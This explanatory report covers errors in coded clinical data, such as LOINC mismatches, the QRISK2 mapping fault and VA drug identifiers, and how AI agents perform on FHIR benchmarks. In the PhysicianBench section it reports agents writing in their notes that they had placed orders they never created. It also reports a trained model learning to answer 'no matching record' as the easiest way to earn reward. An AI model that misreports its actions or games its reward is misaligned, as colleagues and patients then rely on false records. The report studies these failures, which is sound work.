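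Other mismatches could change what a result means. Two centres coded urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, in mass units, while the manufacturer coded it in moles. A laboratory result of 14 mg/dL is normal, and the mass code is correct for it. An agent that received the 14 with the manufacturer's code and no unit would read it as 14 mmol/L, which equals about 39 mg/dL and suggests a kidney problem.

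Some of the codes were plainly wrong because they had been withdrawn or had never been LOINC codes. Cholan and colleagues do not report how many mismatches were of each type, so the 41% mismatch rate is only an upper limit on how often the laboratories were wrong.

In 2020, the US health secretary ordered laboratories to use a shared catalogue of codes for coronavirus tests, which may have improved agreement. The study's table shows agreement on 11 of 14 coronavirus tests (its text gives 9 of 11), compared with 184 of 317 other tests. The coronavirus sample is too small to prove much.

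Later studies also found disagreement. *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers* (Richesson, Campion and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of seven Korean institutions that found inconsistencies in 17% of 962 codes. *Level of Practice and Alignment With the European Electronic Health Record Exchange* (Januário, Marques and colleagues, 2026) compares the codes for diabetes care at two sites. The Hungarian site used 57 codes and the Portuguese site used 26, with only 14 in common.

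Even if all of those codes are correct, an agent that searches Hungarian records with the Portuguese list will miss most of the codes in use. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* (2026) describes this problem at German university hospitals, where a test such as creatinine can have many codes, depending on the unit, fluid and method. When researchers searched for a code that a hospital did not use, more of its patients appeared to have no result. An agent could easily report that those patients had never had the test.

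### Codes for the wrong test or drug

It is more serious when the code stands for a different substance. Marsolo, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the harmonization of structured electronic health record data to reference terminologies*, looked for such errors at the Mayo Clinic, Duke University and the University of Florida. At each one, they took the 200 most common names of laboratory tests and of medications in the original records and compared them with the meaning of the assigned codes. They found these errors, among others:

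| Original name | What the code meant | Records affected |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | Creatinine in serum or plasma | About 266,000 |
| Direct bilirubin (a liver test) | A type of immune cell | About 6,000 |
| Phenylephrine in a syringe | A haemorrhoid treatment | About 50,000 |
| Heparin (a blood thinner) | Lidocaine cream (an anaesthetic) | About 500,000, including some 70 similar errors |

Each error affected under 1% of the records in its category, but the heparin group alone involved about 250,000 patients. At one system, 11 medication names had no code. They accounted for about 2.4 million records, roughly 5% of those examined there, and an agent searching by code would miss them.

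At one health system, some prescriptions named only oxycodone, an opioid, but had the code for a tablet that also contains acetaminophen (paracetamol). An agent using the codes to add up a patient's daily acetaminophen would include doses the patient may not be taking.

One item on the list may not be an error. A system had mapped results called "K" to the code for clot formation time in thromboelastography, a test of how blood clots. Marsolo and colleagues counted this as a mismatch, presumably because K is the symbol for potassium. But thromboelastography also reports clot formation time as K, so without the original test order, nobody can be sure which test the laboratory meant.

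A larger study found a higher error rate. *Knowledge Representation and Management*, a review of research from 2023, reports that McDonald and colleagues checked 179 million test results from two US research databases and found the wrong LOINC code on 4.6% of them. An algorithm they designed cut this to 0.1%. The 4.6% rate is far below the 41% that Cholan and colleagues found, partly because not every mismatch is an error. McDonald and colleagues also counted every result, which gives common tests more weight, while Cholan and colleagues counted each test once.

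### How many records have a code at all

Germany's electronic system for reporting infectious diseases, DEMIS, has received more than 50 million laboratory reports. Suwono and colleagues checked about 100,000 of them in June 2024 and again in August 2025. The share with a LOINC code from the system's official lists fell from 97% to 92%, while the share with a listed SNOMED CT code for the specimen rose from 43% to 62%.

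Laboratories varied widely around these averages. In some, every report had a listed code for the specimen, and in others none did. The figures also measure only whether a report contained a code from the right list, so a report with the code for a throat swab counts as good even if the specimen was blood.

When a code is missing, the local health office can't import the report automatically, so staff copy the information by hand, which is slow but means someone looks at the report. A listed code that is wrong would go straight into the office's software.

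Some US research centres know little about their own mappings. Richesson and colleagues surveyed 64 centres and received 19 replies. Fifteen centres estimated the share of their different laboratory tests that had a LOINC code, and their answers ranged from 8% to 97%, with an average of 74%. Three had a formal procedure for mapping, five had none, and eleven weren't sure whether they had one. Nine used codes from more than one LOINC version. The 45 centres that did not reply may be better or worse.

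Marsolo and colleagues note that 100 to 150 tests can make up 85% of a health system's volume, and hospitals probably map those first. Fewer than a quarter of results therefore probably lack a code, even with an average of 74%. An agent that works well on common tests could still fail on rare ones, where a doctor is also less likely to notice the error.

### A heart-risk calculator that was wrong for years

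General practitioners (GPs) in England use a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The software company TPP built it into SystmOne, its record system for GP practices. When a GP opened the calculator, SystmOne could fill in the patient's details from the record.

The QRISK2 calculator used Read 2 codes for medical conditions, while the SystmOne record system used CTV3, a later version of the same British code system. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes were already missing from the tool before the company integrated it. Errors in mapping Read 2 to CTV3 then made the problem worse.

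Suppose a patient's record listed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, under a CTV3 code missing from the mapping. The calculator would treat the patient as not having the condition and produce a believable but wrong score, perhaps 9% instead of 12%. Since 2014, official guidance has recommended offering statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) to patients who score above 10% if lifestyle changes aren't enough, so this patient would not be offered them.

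TPP itself found the problem in April 2016. *In full*, on the GP news site Pulse, reproduced a health service letter saying that scores might have been wrong since 2009. TPP told GPs to stop using the calculator while it investigated, and had corrected the problem by June. The problem affected around 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices.

Only the scores that relied on data from the record were wrong. If a GP cleared the calculator and typed in the details, the calculator did not use the mapping. The online version of QRISK2 was also correct. Comparing the two versions for a range of patients could have exposed the error at any time in those seven years, but each score looked normal on its own.

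Some risk scores were too high and others too low. In Pulse, the GP Grant Ingrams worried about patients who had a stroke or heart attack after the calculator missed their high risk, and about low-risk patients who had side effects from statins they didn't need. Old and new scores differed fairly little on average, and TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to cross a treatment threshold. The British medicines regulator called the overall risk low (MHRA, 2016).

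After the software was corrected, some patients who were taking statins because of an old score above 10% had a new score below it. The statins had lowered their cholesterol, and therefore their score, so nobody could tell what their risk would have been without treatment. The health service advised GPs to explain this and let patients decide whether to try stopping.

Practices had until October 2017 to finish their reviews. According to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), TPP paid them £6.50 per affected patient, a total of about £1.7 million if practices claimed for everyone.

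### Wrong drug identifiers at the Veterans Affairs department

In October 2020, the VA began replacing its old record system with one from Cerner, now Oracle Health. By 2023, five sites had the new system and 166 medical centres still had the old one. Patients can use any VA site, so both systems share a central database of medications and allergies.

When a doctor at a new site prescribes a drug, the system sends the drug's VA number to the central database. If a doctor at an older site later prescribes the same patient another drug, the old system retrieves that number and checks for dangerous combinations, duplicates and allergies, which depends entirely on the number being right.

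An error in Oracle Health's software changed some of the numbers on their way to the database when the VA's mail-order pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together for the same delivery. Different drugs could then end up with the same number. The record at the new site was still correct, and patients received the right drugs. Case (2024), in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, also found no mistakes by the pharmacy's staff.

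Staff discovered the problem on 31 March 2023, when a doctor at an older site prescribed a drug and got a false warning that it would interact with one from a new site. Staff knew the two drugs do not interact. VA specialists traced the warning to the wrong numbers that same day, and Oracle Health corrected the software on 7 April.

The new sites had been sending wrong numbers since October 2020, almost two and a half years earlier. A wrong number can trigger an unnecessary warning or prevent a needed one. Doctors notice unnecessary warnings, but they may not notice a missing one, because safe prescriptions don't produce warnings either.

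The VA Office of Inspector General reports that about 120,000 patients had wrong drug numbers in the central database, and some 67,000 of them had also received prescriptions at older sites. It also reports that the VA considered everyone with a prescription or an allergy recorded at a new site to be at risk, about 250,000 patients, because the VA's investigation had found further faults, such as missing allergies and discontinued drugs that still appeared as active.

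One patient was harmed because of missing data. The patient needed prednisone, a steroid, for a hormone deficiency, but the prescription from a new site did not appear at an older one, so staff did not provide the drug. Five days after admission, the patient began behaving unusually and had to go to an emergency room. The error was a missing record, not a wrong drug number, so this case doesn't show that the wrong numbers hurt anyone. As of December 2023, the VA did not know whether they had.

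Oracle Health had followed a VA plan to test the connection before using it. The tests checked whether data travelled from the new system to the central database, but not whether the older sites received the correct information.

The correction applied only to new prescriptions. The VA first asked Oracle Health to resend the old data, then withdrew the request and decided to wait until the affected prescriptions expired in April 2024. In the meantime, it told doctors at older sites to check drug combinations by hand for patients who had been to a new site. Nobody confirmed that the doctors received or followed these instructions.

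### What a wrong code does to an agent

People and ordinary software made all of these errors without language models, so the cases don't show how often agents misread codes. But an agent that queries the same databases gets the same wrong codes, which count as wrong evidence by the definition used here.

At the health system that coded chloride as creatinine, an agent searching for a patient's creatinine by its code may get a chloride result, and an agent searching for chloride may find nothing. A typical chloride value is around 100 and a typical creatinine value in mg/dL is around 1, so a careful agent should doubt a creatinine of 102. It would have no such clue with a wrong drug code, because a prescription for heparin and one for lidocaine cream can both be reasonable.

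The VA's old system compared only numbers, but a language model that sees a drug's original name next to its number could notice that the two disagree, which is roughly how Marsolo and colleagues found mapping errors. The model would also have to question an official code, and none of these studies tested whether it would.

This works only if the record still includes the name. At one of the three systems that Marsolo and colleagues examined, the "names" of the drugs given to patients were also numbers, so the researchers could not check those codes. Organisations that convert their records to standard codes should keep the original name and unit with each value and let the agent see them.

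Agents may also start to create such errors. Some of the research centres in the 2025 survey already used web searches or chatbots to keep their mappings up to date, and *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability* (2026) reports a language-model agent that assigned about 90% of LOINC codes correctly. If a hospital saved the incorrect codes in its mapping table without review, every later agent that used the table would treat them as correct.

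## How agents read coded health records

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the standard format for exchanging health records, and many hospital systems use it to give other software access to their data. It defines the structure of the data but lets each hospital choose many of the codes and fields, so hospitals can follow the standard and still record the same fact differently.

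### How FHIR splits up a record

FHIR divides a patient's record into small documents called resources. A Patient resource holds the name and date of birth, an Encounter describes one visit, a Condition is a diagnosis, an Observation is a measurement or laboratory result, and a MedicationRequest is an order for a drug. Resources refer to each other by identifier. This is a simplified Observation:

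`{"resourceType":"Observation","status":"final","subject":"Patient/17","code":{"system":"chartevents-d-items","code":"220210","display":"Respiratory Rate"},"time":"2133-12-31T02:00","value":21,"unit":"insp/min"}`

This Observation records that patient 17 took 21 breaths per minute at 2 a.m. The year is false, to protect the patient's identity. The "code" field has three parts: the list the code comes from, the code itself and a text label. A hospital can enter a LOINC code, a local code or both. This Observation has only a local code.

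Agents usually get these records by searching. The search `Observation?patient=17&code=9279-1` returns only Observations for patient 17 that have the LOINC code for respiratory rate, so it would leave out the record above.

Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, point out that hospitals can also add their own fields, restrict the standard ones and fill in optional ones inconsistently. FHIR itself has six ways to record one drug. It has separate resources for ordering a drug, giving it to a patient, and stating that a patient takes it, and each can either contain the drug's code or refer to a separate Medication resource that contains it. According to Rosenau, Behrend and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data*, the shared rules of Germany's university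 hospitals allow all six.

Most resources also have a status, which can change what they mean. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A MedicationRequest shows that somebody ordered a drug, not that the patient received it. A laboratory result with the status "entered-in-error" is a mistake, not a negative result. A vaccination that took place has the status "completed", but a visit that is over has the status "finished", and "completed" is not a valid status for a visit.

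### FHIR-AgentBench

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 questions that originally came from clinicians. Each question is about one patient in MIMIC-IV, a database of real, anonymised hospital records. The average patient has about 9,000 FHIR resources, which come to 3 million tokens, far more than the models could read at once. Four in five questions need at most two of those resources. The rest need about 70 on average, and one needs 2,257.

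For about 24% of the questions, the correct answer is empty because the patient has no matching record. The researchers kept these questions on purpose, since doctors also ask about things that never happened.

Lee and colleagues built their agents from three tools. One let the agent write its own FHIR searches. Another, the retriever, fetched every resource of one type for a patient, such as all of the patient's Observations. The third was a code interpreter, which ran Python programs on the retrieved data. Single-turn agents could retrieve data only once, while multi-turn agents could look at the results and try again. These are the results for o4-mini:

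| Agent | Needed records found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, own searches | 43% | 25% |
| Single-turn, retriever | 58% | 22% |
| Single-turn, retriever and code | 58% | 33% |
| Multi-turn, retriever | 71% | 20% |
| Multi-turn, retriever and code | 68% | 50% |

The 50% score was the best in the study. With the same tools, Qwen3-32B scored 47%, Llama 3.3 70B 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 44%. A language model graded the answers, and people agreed with 97% of the 500 grades they checked.

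In the multi-turn setting, code raised o4-mini's score from 20% to 50%, although the agent found slightly fewer of the records it needed. Lee and colleagues conclude that models have trouble interpreting FHIR's nested structure without code. Their own breakdown by question type suggests that the amount of data mattered at least as much:

| Records needed for the answer | Multi-turn, without code | Multi-turn, with code |
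|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 97% | 100% |
| Procedures | 92% | 81% |
| Encounters | 89% | 79% |
| Patient details | 0% | 57% |
| Observations | 1% | 37% |
| Medications | 5% | 14% |
| None (no matching record) | 9% | 74% |

When the agent couldn't run code, it was very good at diagnoses, procedures and visits but failed almost completely on Observations, the most numerous record type. Running code made it worse at procedures and visits. The researchers limited every model to 32,000 tokens of context, and one patient's Observations can easily exceed that. A program can filter thousands of records without the model having to read them. Current models accept much longer inputs, so an agent that can't run code might do better on Observations today.

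The empty answers also make the scores harder to interpret. An agent that replied "no such record" to every question would score about 24%, which is better than o4-mini did without code. With code, o4-mini got 74% of the questions with empty answers right, so it must have answered only about 43% of the others correctly.

### Five errors and their causes

In one of the errors that Lee and colleagues describe, the agent had to find the first time that day when a patient's respiratory rate was below 23. It searched for LOINC code 9279-1, got no results and reported that there was no such measurement. The measurement was the 21 shown above, which the hospital had stored under its local code, 220210. The agent lacked the evidence to conclude this, because an empty result could mean either that nobody had measured the patient or that the measurement had a different code. A search for all of that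 day's Observations would have returned the label "Respiratory Rate", but this version of the agent could search only once.

Another question asked how often a patient had "ostomy (output)" after a certain date. An ostomy is a surgical opening through which waste leaves the body, and nurses record how much comes out. The agent retrieved the patient's 98 Procedures, found no ostomy output among them and answered 0. The correct answer was 68, because the hospital stores these measurements as Observations. Here too the agent had not retrieved the evidence, though the word "output" hinted that the question was about a measurement. The agent made a retrieval mistake by searching the wrong type of resource, then misread the empty result as meaning that nothing had happened.

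A third agent had to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, during the last hospital visit. It correctly retrieved 77 MedicationRequests and wrote a program to search them for the drug's name. But the name was in a separate Medication resource that each request referred to, so the program found nothing and the agent answered 0 instead of 1. This error is best described as ignored evidence, because all 77 requests had a field showing that the name was elsewhere. The agent may not have read any of the requests, since its program could search them without printing them. Questions about medications were the hardest type even with code, at 14%.

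The other two errors were wrong counts. An agent was asked how many times a patient "came to the hospital" in the past year and counted two Encounters, although one was an outpatient visit and the expected answer was 1. The agent ignored the Encounter's class field, which distinguishes the two kinds of visit. But outpatients also come to the hospital, so the error was partly due to the question's wording.

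An agent asked to count haemoglobin tests matched on the text label and found three. The reference answer was two, because it counted only tests with the local code 51222. Lee and colleagues treat the third test as a false match, but its label was apparently just "hemoglobin", so it may have been a real haemoglobin measurement from a different kind of test.

To avoid the respiratory rate and haemoglobin errors, the agent should have relied on the label in one case and on the code in the other. An agent that checks both the label and the code, and looks more closely when they disagree, would avoid both errors, but it has to retrieve more data.

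None of the five errors came from wrong evidence. Such errors would be hard to detect with this benchmark because the researchers computed the reference answers from the same hospital database. If the hospital had stored chloride results under the code for creatinine, as one US health system did, an agent that reported chloride as creatinine could be marked correct.

### Why "nothing found" is dangerous

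An empty search result can mean that the event never happened, but it can also mean that the hospital used a different code or resource type, that the record is in another system, or that the search was faulty. Knorr and colleagues warn that one malformed search parameter can return an empty result without an error message. Capitalization can also matter. Five of the 20 German hospitals that Rosenau and colleagues studied wrote their procedure codes in upper case. The national search tool expected lower case, and the server software treated the two as different codes.

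A wrongly reported absence is harder to notice than most misreadings, which leave a value that somebody might doubt. A glucose of 5.4 mg/dL looks wrong to a nurse, but "no penicillin allergy on record" looks normal because most patients have none. Doctors also act on absences, such as when they prescribe penicillin because there is no allergy or operate because the patient takes no blood thinner. The missing prednisone prescription at the VA harmed a patient in this way.

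False negatives can make up a large share of an agent's empty results. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions, 24 of which have no matching record, as in FHIR-AgentBench, and its searches miss the records for a quarter of the other 76. It will find nothing for 43 questions, and for 19 of those (44%) the record exists.

Accuracy scores can hide this, because an agent whose search failed will sometimes be right by luck. Cuturrufo and colleagues demonstrated this with 225 synthetic patients. Their agents had to decide whether a patient's record supported a claim, such as that the patient was vaccinated during the latest completed visit, contradicted it, did both or contained too little evidence. For each question, the researchers varied the same record so that each of the four answers was correct in at least one version.

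GPT-5.6 Luna attempted 3,600 tasks twice, once with ordinary wording and once with a note that FHIR gives completed visits the status "finished". The note raised the share of tasks where the model got the answer, records and searches all right from 40.7% to 51.3%. But on the 900 tasks where the correct answer was "insufficient evidence", the share it answered correctly fell from 49.2% to 29.3%.

The likely reason is that the note fixed the agent's search and exposed its mistakes in interpreting the records. Without the note, the agent found the right visit in 661 of those 900 tasks. In many of the others, it found nothing and answered "insufficient evidence", which happened to be correct. With the note, it found the visit in all 900 tasks but often drew the wrong conclusion from the records. In tasks where it found the visit both with and without the note, its accuracy barely changed. The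 researchers caution that this comparison doesn't prove the cause, but the same pattern appeared in two models on 48 new patients.

The note's benefit varied greatly between models. On those 48 patients, it raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success from 35.9% to 80.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each tested on a separate set of 48, showed no clear change.

Training can also reward an agent for reporting that it found nothing. When Knorr and colleagues trained a small model on FHIR-AgentBench questions, it first learned to report no matching record, which was the easiest way to earn a reward. It later learned to answer questions that required the data, but then got somewhat worse at questions that had no matching record.

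### Newer models on the same questions

Knorr and colleagues tested several models on 424 FHIR-AgentBench questions, with a retriever and a Python tool:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% |
| o4-mini | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% |
| GLM-5 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on this benchmark | 77% |

Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, did much better than the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 after training on the same server. The researchers conclude that the small model had lacked specialised experience rather than capacity. This fits the errors above, since knowing that this hospital uses 220210 for respiratory rate helps more than general medical knowledge. The trained model still followed references from requests to Medication resources only some of the time. The study did not test it on another hospital's server, where many of the conventions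 it learned would be wrong.

*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) tested four open models on 100 of the benchmark's questions while deliberately introducing faults into the data tools. Qwen3.5 was right in 89 of 500 attempts and GPT-OSS in 133 of 500. MedGuard, a system for making agents more reliable, raised these counts to 130 and 187, but its advantage over giving the agents better instructions was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither study included the strongest models of 2026, so the best score on the benchmark without special training is probably now higher than 59%.

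### When the agent places orders

MedAgentBench is the best-known test in which agents also write to the record. It has 300 tasks written by physicians, based on the records of 100 patients. Some only require looking up a value, while others may require ordering a test, a drug or a referral. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best original score, 69.7%. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's score to 91% with better instructions and tools, and to 98% after the agent received notes on its earlier mistakes.

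One of those notes concerned empty results. The task was to find a patient's last HbA1c result and order a new test if it was more than a year old. The instruction didn't cover patients with no result, so the agent sometimes ordered a test for them and sometimes didn't. The note's rule was to treat "no result" as "more than a year old", which is sensible if the patient was never tested. But if the agent missed a recent result because it searched under the wrong code, the patient gets an unnecessary blood test.

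By July 2026, several models scored around 90% without such notes. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Cura 1T* that their own medical model scored 94.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 93.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.3% and GPT-5.5 89.4%. Kimi-K2.6, the base model for Cura 1T, scored 84.7%. It often chose the right action but wrote an order that the server rejected, for example because a code was wrong or a required field was missing.

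These scores are weak evidence of how well agents prescribe. According to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), only three of the 300 tasks require ordering a drug. Two of the ten task types involve drugs, so if the types are equal in size, an agent that never ordered a drug would make the right decision in 57 of the 60 drug-related tasks. The agents also seem to get more help than those in FHIR-AgentBench. In the examples published by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, the agent's plan contains the codes "K" for potassium and "A1C" before its first search, which suggests that the instructions supplied them.

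MedAgentBench also never saves the orders. It checks that an order is valid JSON and replies that it succeeded. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes sent orders to an address where a real record server would have rejected them, and still received the success message, which gave them false evidence that the orders had worked.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs, using two small open models at two randomness settings. With Llama 3.1 8B at the more random setting, the orders differed across the five runs in all 43 tasks that led to any order. In 28 of the 43, the code, the dose or the substance tested differed. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark gave every run the same failing grade, so the score did not reflect the differences. The other three combinations of model and setting never varied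 in code, dose or substance. Much larger models may be more consistent.

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, built a harder test in which the server saves the orders and a program checks the drug, dose and frequency. Its 100 tasks come from real consultations between family doctors and specialists, and take an average of 27 tool calls. Three models have scores on both tests:

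| Model | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 12 models on PhysicianBench, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 28% of the tasks. Different teams produced the two columns using different agent software, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much harder the long tasks are.

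The agents' main difficulty was probably clinical reasoning rather than misread data. On average across the models, 50% of failed checks concerned clinical reasoning and 12% concerned data retrieval. However, some of the reasoning failures may have involved misreadings. Claude Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed pantoprazole, which is one. Agents also often wrote in their notes that they had ordered something when they had not created the order, which would mislead a colleague who read only the note.

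*FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller test, with 43 tasks in booking appointments and genetic testing, and it also checks the state of the server afterwards. The agents it tested confused resource types too, but less often when they had a memory of earlier tasks.

### Demonstration data and real hospitals

Demonstration data could exaggerate the problem because MIMIC-IV uses many local codes. The FHIR standard specifies code 9279-1 for respiratory rate, so a search at a hospital that follows the standard would have found the measurement that the agent missed. Rosenau and colleagues found that German university hospitals use the same codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs fairly consistently, because the billing system requires them. An agent searching by standard code would do much better there. PhysicianBench converts its records to standard codes, so it may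 be closer to those hospitals.

FHIR-AgentBench is in some ways easier than working with real hospital records. All its records come from one source and one conversion program, so an agent that works out a convention once can rely on it throughout. Lee and colleagues also left out questions that the data can't answer. Where a term was unclear, they added hints that a doctor in a hurry would not, for example that "SpO2" appears in the records as "oxygen saturation pulse oximetry".

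Rosenau and colleagues found problems in the 20 hospitals' data that a single source would not reveal. Some medication administration records lacked the required status, so it was unclear whether the patient had received the drug. Hospitals marked invalid laboratory results in different ways, sometimes with their own codes. For 368 laboratory codes, at least one hospital used a different unit from the one the national search tool expected. In 59 cases, the units differed only in whether the "l" for litre was capitalized. In another 177, they differed by a power of ten, such as µg/dL and mg/L.

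These figures count departures from what the search tool expected, so not all of them are errors by the hospitals. The tool searched only for drugs that staff had recorded as given, and only where the record referred to a separate Medication resource. The agent that missed the famotidine prescription had assumed the opposite, that the drug's name would be inside the request. The German tool would have found no matching patients at a hospital that stored the name there, even if patients had taken the drug.

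## Documentation, semantic layers and ontologies

When an agent misreads a field because nobody told it what the field means, an organisation can explain the field in the prompt or use software that builds queries from approved definitions, so that the agent never handles the raw fields. Either way, somebody has to know the right meaning and write it down. Many of the studies that measure the benefit come from companies that sell such software.

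### One question with four kinds of help

In one question from *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a Google platform for testing data agents, a simulated Czech bank wants to rank its districts by "Net Deposit Inflow". The bank's codebook defines this as money coming in minus money going out, excluding loans and interest. The transactions table marks incoming money as "PRIJEM" and outgoing money as "VYDAJ" or "VYBER". Another column, "k_symbol", contains "UVER" for loans and "UROK" for interest, and is empty for ordinary transfers.

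Suppose one district had five transactions:

| Transaction | Type | k_symbol | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A salary arrives | PRIJEM | (empty) | 1,000 |
| The bank pays out a loan | PRIJEM | UVER | 5,000 |
| The bank pays interest | PRIJEM | UROK | 20 |
| A customer withdraws cash | VYBER | (empty) | 300 |
| A customer pays a household bill | VYDAJ | SIPO | 200 |

The correct answer is 1,000 − 300 − 200 = 500. An agent that sees only the schema will probably subtract all outgoing money from all incoming money and get 5,520.

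A data dictionary in the prompt gives the agent the definition, but the agent still has to write the query. It might naturally exclude loans and interest with the filter `k_symbol NOT IN ('UVER','UROK')`. In SQL, comparing an empty cell with anything gives "unknown", so this filter also drops the salary and the cash withdrawal. Only the household bill is left, and the answer is −200. The codebook mentions that ordinary transfers have an empty k_symbol, but the agent has to realise that the filter will therefore drop them.

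A curated note is written for one question. It might give the exact formula and specify that rows with an empty k_symbol should be counted, so the agent only has to translate the note into SQL.

With a semantic layer, someone defines the metric once, including the exclusions, the treatment of empty cells and the link from transactions to districts. The agent then requests "net_deposit_inflow" grouped by district, highest first, and the software generates the same SQL every time. This prevents the agent from forgetting an exclusion, although it can still request the wrong metric.

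An ontology for this bank might contain the concepts District, Account and Transaction, with Customer Deposit, Customer Withdrawal, Loan Payment and Interest Payment as kinds of transaction. A mapping ties each concept to the database, for example by classifying every row with "UVER" as a Loan Payment. The agent then adds up the Customer Deposits in each district and subtracts the Customer Withdrawals. It no longer has to interpret the codes, but it still needs the formula unless the ontology includes it. In practice, semantic layers and ontologies overlap, and some vendors call their semantic layers ontologies.

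### Notes written for each question

The BIRD benchmark comes with a note for each question, called "evidence", such as "NBA refers to lgID = 'NBA'" (quoted in *Dubo-SQL*, 2024). Several teams have measured performance without the notes. The figures for GPT-4 and for people come from BIRD's creators, as cited in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026). *Companion Agents* (2026) provides the figures for two text-to-SQL systems, DAIL-SQL and RSL-SQL, and also tested notes that a program had compiled from the database.

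| | No notes | Compiled notes | BIRD's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | not tested | 54.9% |
| DAIL-SQL | 39.5% | 53.7% | 57.9% |
| RSL-SQL | 52.0% | 56.5% | 64.7% |
| People | 72.4% | not tested | 93.0% |

The notes raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points for both people and GPT-4. Without them, expert readers couldn't find the information in the database either, which suggests that it was missing. The compiled notes recovered 77% of the lost accuracy for DAIL-SQL but only 35% for RSL-SQL, which already had its own method of matching words to columns.

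These gains overstate what ordinary documentation can do. *DIVER* (2026) measured a large overlap between BIRD's notes and the reference queries, so the notes give away part of the answer. Real users don't have notes written in advance for their specific questions. Some of BIRD's notes are also wrong, as Zhu and Choi's corrections showed. *SEED* (2025) found flaws in the notes for about 7% of the development set.

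### A few pages of definitions

A general document that someone writes before the questions arrive is a more realistic remedy. Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested one on a sample database of a retail company with 25 tables. Both work at Cube, which sells a semantic layer. Each model had one attempt at writing a query, without tools, either from the schema alone or from the schema and a document of about 2,200 tokens. They report results for 99 questions:

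| Model | Schema only | Schema and document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The document included a rule to use the latest day from a table that records the stock of each product in each shop every day. Without the rule, models often added up all the days. The data covers 1,096 days, from 2007 to 2009, so a shop that always had 50 units of a product would seem to have 54,800. The document also specified that promotion number 1 means "No Discount" and that "last quarter" should count back from the end of 2009, when the data stops.

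Most of the remaining failures involved either things the document didn't cover, such as percentiles, or queries with a complicated structure. Rumiantsau and Fokeev suggest adding more definitions, which would probably help with the first kind.

The test favours documentation in some ways. The questions deliberately included some that depend on unstated conventions. The analyst who wrote the document had not seen the questions "in their final form", so earlier drafts could have influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, including its own, although this should have affected both conditions about equally. The size of the gain is still plausible. The paper cites a much larger one from a study of 60 drug-safety questions at Bayer, in which a similar document raised GPT-4's accuracy from 8.3% to 78.3%.

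A different test found almost no benefit. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, gave agents 104 questions that each required several databases. Four of the eleven researchers work at Hasura, which sells a data agent. The agents could have a description of the databases and a set of hints about problems such as book numbers that begin with "bid_" in one table and "bref_" in another:

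| Model | Descriptions and hints | Descriptions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 50% | 43% |

These agents could inspect the data, and without descriptions they made three to nine more tool calls per attempt. Many of the hints described problems that an agent can see by looking at a few rows, but more tool calls would not show an agent that "sales" means online sales in the retail company's reports. Documentation seems most useful when it records decisions that can't be inferred from the data. Ma and colleagues also attribute about 90% of wrong answers to a bad plan or faulty code, which descriptions of the data can do little to prevent.

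### When the agent has to find the document

SynthCorp varies how much context the agent gets. It simulates the business events of seven companies, such as a coffee chain that starts recording customers' choice of milk, and each event updates the tables and the company's documents together. The agents had 256 tasks in four settings:

| Setting | Gemma 4 26B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
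|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 33.3% | 41.9% | 54.6% |
| Schema and the best-matching document | 42.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% |
| Agent with search tools | 54.6% | 76.6% | 86.6% |
| Agent with direct access to files | 47.1% | 77.7% | 88.8% |

One document added 9 to 17 points for at most 1,500 extra tokens. Letting the agent search on its own added another 12 to 20 points, partly because a third of the tasks that needed documents needed more than one. The scores are slightly too low, because 56% of Claude Opus 5.5's failures with file access were correct answers in an unexpected format. With those counted as correct, it solved 94% of the tasks.

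At the simulated logistics company, however, the single document lowered every model's score, from 66.7% to 47.4% for Gemma, from 77.2% to 63.2% for DeepSeek and from 82.5% to 80.7% for Claude. With only 19 tasks, this could be chance, but an incomplete document could also have led the models away from a reading they would otherwise have got right.

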